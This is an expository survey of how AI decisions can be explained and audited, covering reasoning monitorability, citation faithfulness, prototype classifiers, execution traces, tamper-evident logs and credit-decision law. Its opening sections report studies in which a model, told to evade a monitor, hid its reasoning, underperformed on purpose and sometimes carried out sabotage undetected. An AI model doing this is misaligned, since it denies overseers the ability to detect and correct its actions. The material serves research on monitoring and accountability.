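Companies that run AI systems often want only to catch misbehaviour, not to explain every answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can catch misbehaviour from the reasoning text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's wording, which refers to how much "incriminating information" the text contains.

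*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposes scoring a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaving runs it catches by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The paper found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that the training it studied had not made reasoning much harder to monitor.

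By September 2026 the direction had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability fell compared with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. The overview gives no figures, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability at most output lengths. Forkast News gives a second-hand figure of 60.9 per cent for Astra's control over its own reasoning text, against 16.1 per cent for Sol.

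OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it told the model to evade the monitor. The standard evaluations also showed a decline, but the most worrying findings came from the adversarial tests. In those, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These tests show that Astra can hide its reasoning when told to, but it may or may not do so without that instruction.

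OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging if the flags were based mainly on the model's actions. But if the monitor also relied on the reasoning text, a model that reveals less in it would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

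Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs its text through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its calculation without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's use of the technique alarmed them. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

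### Tasks too hard to do silently

The results of the hint tests may not apply to tasks that require many steps that depend on one another. A model can follow a professor's preference for answer C without any working, so the influence can easily leave no trace. In a task with many dependent steps, the model can do only some of them between one word and the next. It has to write down the other intermediate results, and a monitor can read them.

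Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, developed this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave models harmful tasks that were too hard to complete without written reasoning. The models could learn to disguise what they were doing, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, changed the hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model needed a long calculation to use a hint, the calculation nearly always appeared in its text.

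OpenAI reasons similarly about Astra. It has found no sign that the model hides a second message inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This inference depends on the search for hidden messages having been good enough. The risk also extends to harder tasks as models learn to do more without writing, and looped designs directly increase how much they can do this way.

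In the bank example, a current model can easily divide 980 by 2,510 without writing it out, so the written calculation is weak evidence of how it reached its decision. Reconciling a year of statements from four accounts is much harder, so the model probably used the running totals it wrote down. A preference for applicants from famous companies takes no calculation, so the officer still has to test for it by changing the letterhead.

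## Does the evidence a model cites support its answer, and did the model use it?

A language model can also cite a source for each statement it writes. If it writes "Take-home pay is 2,510" and links the figure to page 2 of the payslip, the loan officer can open the page and see whether it supports the statement. As with the bank's stored passages, the citation doesn't show that the payslip influenced what the model wrote. Conversely, a false item in a system's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*.

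### How an answer gets its citations

Many systems search for relevant text before they write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program retrieves a few passages, numbers them and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model adds a passage's number to each sentence it writes.

A model can also quote its sources as it writes. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) read pages found by a search engine and backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Software can confirm that a quotation appears on the page, but it can still mislead without the sentences around it.

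Other systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. A page found this way can't have influenced the answer unless the model also read it during training, and the search gives no evidence of that. These systems look for pages that agree with the answer, so the search can only show that the answer has support. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024).

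When a model searches before answering, the passages it retrieves can influence its answer, but they don't always. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it retrieves a passage that contains the answer. The model can still write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite the passage. The output is the same as if the model had relied on the passage. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of citation post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and causally affected it.

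### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose a model writes five statements about the Eiffel Tower, with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
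| It opened in 1889 | [1] supports it | yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | the same [1] supports it | yes |
| It is 330 metres tall | [2] supports it, [3] is about another tower | yes |
| Workers repaint it about every seven years | [4] supports it, [5] is about paint prices | yes |
| About six million people visit it each year | [6] is about the Louvre | no |

The first two statements share a sentence and a citation. Four of the five statements are supported, so recall is 80 per cent. Three of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 50 per cent. Deleting [3], [5] and [6] would raise precision to 100 per cent and leave recall unchanged. Deleting the last statement and its citation would raise recall to 100 per cent, so a system can improve its score by making fewer statements.

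The scores also depend on how the evaluator treats partial support. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats all the traffic it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited source covers only the hub, and the model added the switch from memory. The sentence fails a test of full support, but its citation would count towards precision under the scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which accept a citation that backs some of the key points.

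Neither measure tests whether the source is right. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about food science, lists three places where an error can enter: the answer may not match the retrieved facts, the search may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong or incomplete. A perfect recall score rules out only the first.

### How often do the sources check out?

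Human raters judged GopherCite's answers to be both plausible and supported on 80 per cent of a set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that called for longer explanations. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people audit four commercial AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences (recall), and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The benchmark ALCE, also from 2023, made it possible to score recall and precision automatically, using a smaller model to judge whether a passage implies a statement. On the questions that needed long answers, even the best systems tested lacked complete support about half the time. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes ALCE's citation format as the de facto standard.

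AI research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report, have since made citations more common and harder to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on 130 queries. A program extracted each cited claim and opened the link. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are some of the results:

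| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would therefore greatly overestimate how well the citations support the answer. But the scoring is strict, because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not be meant to cover. The program also checks each source separately, so it can mark a claim that combines facts from two pages as unsupported by either.

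Citation scores are higher on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the 2025 benchmark DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test built from real user requests, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The tasks, models and scoring rules differ, so these scores don't establish whether citations have improved.

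Onweller and colleagues also varied how many calls the agents could make to tools such as web search. When the limit rose from two calls to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that passed the fact check fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suggest that the models attribute more facts to the wrong pages as the number of sources grows, although agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

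*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the stage at which citations go wrong in research systems that divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An AI judge compared sampled sentences from each agent with the text that agent had received. Searchers that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of their sentences. A searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0 per cent.

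In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input didn't fully support. In the rest, the evidence was there but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the orchestrator had relied on uncited notes. An unsupported sentence in a report therefore isn't necessarily invented. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall by 5 per cent. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76 per cent of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

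In medical answers, too, real citations often don't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers or trials. An AI judge found that 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent partly supported it and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. Precision is therefore 37 per cent, or 84 per cent if partial support counts. A second judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6 per cent. The audit found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer, so a doctor can't judge an answer's citations by its general quality. Patients' questions are usually easier than unsolved research problems, so the rates may differ for them.

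### Changing the passage

Reading a source is enough to check whether it supports the answer, but testing whether the model used it requires changing the source and running the model again. In the loan example, the officer could change the payslip figure from 2,510 to 2,710. If the model now reports 2,710, it used the payslip. If it still reports 2,510, it got the figure from another document.

For questions of general knowledge, the model may also answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues gave six small open models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. When a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, a program replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. Some answers followed the edit, as when one model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited the altered passages. Other answers did not follow it. When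 asked about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model gave the true date of 1977 and cited three passages, although the program had changed the date in the passages to 1952.

The share of answers that kept the original number ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7 per cent for Llama 3.1, with eight billion. The four larger models included a citation in 89 to 100 per cent of these answers, about as often as when they followed the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether the model relied on the passages.

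The result depends on how far the program moves a date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the top row gives the fairest estimate. That estimate still may not describe ordinary use, where the model's memory and the passage usually agree and both may contribute to the answer. A model's ability to answer from memory is also a poor guide to whether it will do so when given passages. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right number without passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those.

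In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen model gave a more helpful answer, which included both the altered number from the source and the number the model had memorized, and noted that the source seemed to be wrong. Such an answer shows the reader which number came from the source and which came from the model's memory.

The measured rates depend heavily on small details of the experiment. In an early version, the program changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read "2016" in the title of a passage about the 2016 Olympics. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The models tested are small by current standards, and the test covers only numbers, so the rates may not hold for the models behind today's research agents.

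### Can a support check detect an unused source?

Checking a citation against an unaltered passage can't show whether the model used that passage. If the answer and the passage both give 1977, the citation is correct whether or not the model relied on the passage.

Abbas and colleagues also tried support checks on the altered passages, using language models trained to judge whether one text implies another. These checkers did no better than chance. For the 7-billion Qwen model, the AUC was 0.532 when the checker read only the cited passage. The researchers' explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, fits ordinary use but not this test, because here the cited passage never contained the number the model had remembered. When the model followed the passages instead, the cited passage contained the answer's number in 96.5 per cent of cited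 answers. A checker that compared the numbers would therefore have separated nearly all the cases. The test shows that these checkers overlook a wrong date, which is a serious fault in a tool for auditing citations.

The best of the ten detection methods, which compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, reached an average AUC of 0.79. Because answers from memory are rare, only 45 per cent of the warnings from even the best flagging rule were correct, and the rest would have sent readers to recheck a sound citation.

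### Planting words in the wrong passage

Another test leaves the true source unchanged and adds a distraction. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, appended them to other documents and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated a statement, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if that document was random, 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent if the model had already cited it for something else.

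*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the document anyway. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

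For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The control, which had no planted words, mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. The researchers had selected these passages because they were cited, so counting any citation to the passage gave a control rate of 100 per cent. The raw rates of 79 to 90 per cent with planted words are therefore not evidence that the words attracted citations.

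Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

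The planting test shows that the model chooses citations by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The researchers concede that the cited passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. The altered-number test shows where the answer came from but not how the model chose the citation. The rates of 1 to 16 per cent and 3 to 57 per cent therefore measure different things. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) helps to connect the two results. It compared the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model when given a supporting document and when given an irrelevant one. As Abbas and colleagues summarise the finding, the model produces the citation by shallow rules that run in parallel with producing the answer.

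### Influence from sources that nobody cites

Deleting passages can reveal influences that the citations leave out. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited only the two documents that contain the relevant facts. The researchers then deleted each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Deleting one of the two cited documents had little effect, while deleting any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or which documents the model cited.

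Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, ran a larger test on agents that explore a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and other entities joined by links. The agents typically visited ten to twelve entities per question and cited about two. The researchers deleted different groups of entities and had the agent start again. These are the results for the standard agent on 25 questions that the model couldn't answer from memory:

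| Entities deleted | Answers changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| All the cited ones | 76% | 36% |
| The same number at random | 31% | 84% |
| All except the cited ones | 40% | 68% |
| Those visited but not cited | 32% | 68% |

The cited entities clearly affected the answers. Deleting them changed far more answers than deleting random entities did, and accuracy fell by more than half. The researchers also conclude that uncited entities influenced the answers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Deleting the uncited entities changed about as many answers as random deletion did, and accuracy fell from 76 to 68 per cent, a difference of two questions.

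As with rationales, deleting a passage can fail to reveal its influence when the same information appears elsewhere. If two passages state the same date, changing the date in both avoids this problem. To identify every document that might have influenced an answer, an auditor needs a record of everything the system read, not only what it cited.

### Pictures as evidence

An image classifier can offer a resemblance as its evidence, as in Rudin's proposal to compare parts of a new picture, such as a bird's head, with stored parts of training pictures. She and her colleagues built this as ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) describe in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a picture in four steps:

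1. A deep network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers for each position.
2. The model compares each list with its prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the list for the nearest patch in a training picture of the right class, so that there is a real patch to show the user.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest position in the grid and converts its squared distance d² into a similarity score.
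4. A weighted sum of the scores gives the total for each class.

The formula for the score is

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 4 gives about 0.2. With a weight of 1, a close match to a sparrow's head therefore adds 2.4 points to the total for that sparrow.

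The strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of a citation's. The influence is certain, because the similarity score is part of the sum that decides the class. But the user can't verify that the network found the two patches similar for the reasons a person would. Someone who sees two heads side by side may assume that the beak shape matched, when the network responded to the colour or the blur of the background. Each position in the grid can also contain information from a much wider area than the patch shown on the screen.

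In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that the two kinds of similarity can diverge widely. They altered a photograph in ways people would hardly notice and got prototypes to match unrelated parts of the picture. Traces of ordinary JPEG compression could also mislead the network, so the problem can arise without deliberate tampering, which might be rare in practice. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) had people rate the similarity of matched patches and found that these ratings differed from the network's.

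One fix is to tell the user which visual properties affected the similarity score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because...*, altered one property of a picture at a time, such as its hue, texture or contrast, and measured how much the score changed. If the score drops when the hue changes but not when the texture does, the display can list colour as important for this match.

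*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) offers another repair, which changes the training. It produces two altered versions of each training picture and trains the network to assign the same prototypes to corresponding patches in both. The network learns to ignore differences that people would ignore, such as a small shift in brightness, but only for the kinds of alteration that the designers include. If every photograph of one bird species has the same leafy background, both versions will contain the leaves, and the network can still use them to recognise the bird.

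## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed later?

Citations can omit passages that influenced an answer. If a declined applicant complains a year later, the bank can look for those passages only if it recorded the whole run. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* calls this requirement traceability. Nobody can compute an explanation of a system's decision afterwards unless the right data was stored while the system was running.

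Traceability is hardest for AI agents. An agent is a language model inside a program. The program carries out the actions the model requests, such as a search, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next action. One decision can involve dozens of these steps.

### What an execution trace contains

An execution trace is the stored record of one run. If a bank's agent handles a loan application, the trace should contain:

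- the instructions, including the bank's lending policy and the loan officer's request
- the documents the agent retrieved, in the version it read
- every tool call with its result, such as a query to a credit bureau and the reply
- every note the agent read from or wrote to its memory, a store that carries information from one session to the next
- messages to and from other agents
- the model's written reasoning and its final output.

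The bank has to store the bureau's reply in full, because the same query may return something different next year. It also needs the model's version number and settings to repeat the run.

When a run's text grows too long for the model, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which may drop an instruction such as "count only the applicant's own debts". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording which constraints each summary kept or dropped, along with a pointer to the full transcript.

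### A run as a graph

A log lists events in order of time. It may show that the agent read a payslip at 10:02 and declined the application at 10:03, but this doesn't establish that the payslip had anything to do with the refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore represent a run as a graph. Its nodes are items with content, such as documents, memory notes and answers, and steps that the agent carried out. Nine types of link connect them:

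| Link | When it holds | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | the program gave the item to the step | read the log |
| Generate | the step produced the item | read the log |
| Update | a new version replaced an old one in the same place | read the log, if the store keeps versions |
| Trigger | the step would not have happened without the item or an earlier step | rerun without it, unless the program itself started the step in response to an event |
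| Depend-on | the step would have gone differently without the item or an earlier step | rerun with a change |
| Derive | one item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | compare the two |
| Support | the item's content, taken as true, gives good reason to accept the claim or action | have a person or model judge |
| Contradict | the two items cannot both be true | have a person or model judge |
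| Invalidate | a later item, at least as authoritative, means nobody should rely on the earlier one | have a person or model judge |

A more detailed log can't establish links that require a rerun or a judgement. Wang and colleagues advise developers of auditable agents to log each step, then spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable and on writing clear rules for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Recording every token would cost more without providing either the ability to replay runs or those rules.

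### The note about a brother

Suppose the agent declines an application and writes "Decline: her employment contract ends in five months". Before deciding, it read four items:

1. the employer's letter, which gives the end date of the contract
2. the bank's policy, which allows a refusal if the contract has less than six months to run
3. a payslip
4. a memory note from an earlier session, "Her brother defaulted on a loan here".

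The note is false, because the applicant has no brother. Even if it were true, it wouldn't justify the refusal, since the policy counts only the applicant's own record.

The bank reruns the decision many times because a language model's output can vary by chance. With all four items, the agent declines in 18 of 20 runs. Without the note, it declines in 2 of 20. When the bank removes only the payslip, the agent declines about as often as it does with all four items.

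The graph now has use links from the decision step to all four items and a generate link from the step to the refusal. The letter and the policy have support links to the refusal. The step also has a depend-on link to the note, which has no support link to anything.

A list of supporting evidence would contain only the letter and the policy. The list would be accurate, because the two documents together justify a refusal under the bank's rules, but it would omit the reason the agent refused this applicant.

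Wang and colleagues' method for extracting evidence from a graph does slightly better. It removes the use, generate, update, trigger and depend-on links, then adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the item supports the claim. The note and the payslip both get candidate links to the refusal, so an auditor who sees only this view can't tell which of them changed the outcome.

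When the bank discovers the error, it can add an invalidate link and leave the note in the record. Deleting the note would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Keeping it also lets the bank search for every other decision that used it.

The search for the cause took few runs because there were only four items to test. If an agent had read 50 items and the bank tested each with 20 reruns, the bank would need 1,000 runs to examine one refusal. It would probably have to start with the items that look most suspicious.

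### Three gaps in the research

Wang and colleagues reviewed 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and three standards or specifications. They found that few systems keep detailed records and use them for more than one or two purposes, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and finding the cause of a failure. Systems that check citations mostly ignore tools and memory, while systems that control tool calls often don't check whether the evidence supports a claim.

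None of the 25 benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to final action and repair. None supplies correct answers for three or more of the nine link types, and none scores whether a system repaired the damage after an error. The descriptions of the recording systems the survey covers also don't report any protection against later tampering, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

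The researchers chose the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they warn that a kind of system missing from their tables may still exist. They also rated the works jointly, without an independent second rater. The choice of works affects the tampering gap most, because projects outside the survey do address tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several of these projects and a draft internet standard for agent logs with linked hashes. Like the survey, it finds that the mainstream tracing platforms are designed for a cooperative operator. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no single audit format is widely adopted.

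### What makes a record trustworthy?

The program around the model should write the record. If the model writes "I consulted the payslip", that is only a claim, whereas the program can log when it gave the model the file. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises an agent's tool calls from outside the agent's machine and records every decision there, so the agent doesn't control the log.

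The record should also be complete, which is difficult to verify. A program can record only what passes through it, so the log will miss any files the agent opens by another route. Wang and colleagues found no agreed measure of completeness, because the missing part of a trace is unrecorded. They suggest testing a recorder on runs that a second, exhaustive recorder also captures.

Accurate times matter because the order of events can decide who was at fault. If the bank marked the note about the brother as false on Monday and the agent used it on Tuesday, the memory system failed to apply a correction. If the agent used the note first, nobody had yet found the error. A program needs only the trace to search for items that were used after they were invalidated.

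Linked hashes protect the record against later changes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same code. In aiAuthZ, each row's hash covers the hash of the row before it:

hashᵢ = SHA-256(hashᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

Suppose row 7 records that the agent read the note about the brother, and an employee edits the row to hide this. The row no longer matches its hash. If the employee also replaces that hash, row 8 no longer matches, because it still contains the old hash. The employee would have to recompute the hashes in every later row to make the chain consistent again.

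Somebody with full control of the database can rewrite the hash chain. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party or to storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain would not match the outside copy. Rows added after the last copy lack this protection until the bank sends the next one.

Recording each event takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A run with 1,000 events would therefore add about half a megabyte of records, although the documents themselves need separate storage.

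A bank may have to erase the personal data in an applicant's payslip but still keep the audit trail. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a short code for each document rather than the document itself, so the operator can erase the document without breaking the chain. The record still proves that the agent read a particular file, and if the applicant has kept her copy, the bank can check whether it matches the code. But if no copy survives, nobody can rerun the decision.

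Even an unaltered record can be wrong. If a model judged that a letter supported a refusal and the program logged this, the hashes show only that nobody changed the logged judgement later.

A trace of one run also omits decisions that people made beforehand. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a record that links technical events to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can find out who authorised each change. For the bank, this would include who approved the new model version and who set the six-month limit on employment contracts. If those people also write down their reasons, the record will contain the kind of justification that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules.

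### What even a perfect record leaves out

In *Interpretable Context Methodology*, Van Clief and McDermott (2026) describe a way to run an agent through numbered folders, with each stage's output saved in a file that a person can read and edit. They write that "there is nothing to explain because nothing was hidden" and call such a pipeline "inherently interpretable."

The files make it much easier to find and correct an error between stages. In the loan example, though, a folder could contain the letter, the policy, the payslip, the note and the refusal, all readable, and still not show how the network got from the first four to the refusal. The reruns established that the note changed the decision, but not why a relative's default counted against the applicant or what other facts would have had the same effect.

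A bank that holds the model's weights could store them too and repeat the calculation, but nobody could interpret it. If the bank rents the model from another company, it may not be able to repeat the run once that company retires the model. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a model's parameters also contain no links to the training data by default. An auditor who suspects that the model learned to treat relatives of defaulters as higher risks therefore can't look up from the weights which texts caused this.

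The record for a scorecard can fit on one line: "Scorecard version 3; missed payments 2; debt ratio 0.5". With the two-line formula from the lending example and the bank's 30 per cent limit, anyone can recompute the refusal from that line, without stored reasoning or reruns. The bank still needs a source for each input, because the line doesn't prove that the applicant missed two payments.

### What the law requires

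The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A bank therefore has to work out for itself which events to record so that a loan decision can be traced.

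Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

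Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems and the decision significantly harms their interests. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not the network's internal calculation. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

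The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

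According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the person affected to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

This means a deep network can satisfy the right, provided the bank can rerun it with changed inputs. However, a few examples of changed results may not amount to the "principles actually applied". In the loan example, the bank might truthfully tell the applicant that the agent would have approved her if her contract were a year longer, but that describes a result for different data, and she still would not learn about the note.

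In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give declined applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request the reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Lenders must generally keep consumer loan applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months.

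The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how these duties apply to algorithms in Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the use of sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), among 67 documents withdrawn during a review. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The circulars were interpretations, so withdrawing them left the Act and Regulation B in force.

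### Which designs could meet these duties?

A lender can read the reasons for a US credit refusal almost directly from a scorecard. The commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.6, while the declined applicant had two missed payments and a ratio of 0.5. Missed payments added 0.9 more to her log-odds than to the group's average, and debt added 0.2 less, so missed payments were the reason for the refusal.

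The table compares three designs from earlier examples. In the middle one, a network reads the documents and fills in a form, and a scorecard makes the decision.

| Duty | Scorecard | Network that fills in a form, plus scorecard | Agent with a full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events (AI Act) | inputs and version number | also the form's answers, their source passages and the network's version | everything the agent read, called and wrote, with all versions |
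| Allow oversight (AI Act) | check the inputs and recalculate | correct an answer and recalculate | check the documents, rerun or overrule the agent |
| Explain the decision (AI Act and GDPR) | translate the formula into plain words | explain the scorecard, but not how the network read the documents | describe the agent's role and test which changes alter the result |
| Give the principal reasons (Regulation B) | compare the points | compare the points, after checking the answers for hidden information | test the stated reason and search for others |

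The middle design comes close to the scorecard if the form asks narrow questions. A concept bottleneck with a linear predictor also comes close, but if it has leakage or a residual channel, the named concepts may not be the actual reasons for its output.

The agent can meet the logging duty as well as the others, though it takes more resources. Its trace also gives the person overseeing it something to check, but a reviewer may still miss the error in it. The agent is weakest at giving reasons. If the bank copied the agent's words into the refusal notice, the applicant would read that her employment contract was too short. The letter and the policy would support that statement, but the notice would omit a principal reason for the refusal, which Regulation B's commentary doesn't allow.

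## Do people make better decisions when they can inspect these outputs?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of AI advice improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that most explanations describe the model's process instead. For example, a loan officer can spend an hour reading an agent's trace and still uphold a refusal she should have overturned, if the trace doesn't make the refusal easier to judge.

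On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the bank's agent cites a payslip for a figure it took from the bank statements, the officer can still confirm it on the payslip.

### When is an answer easy to check?

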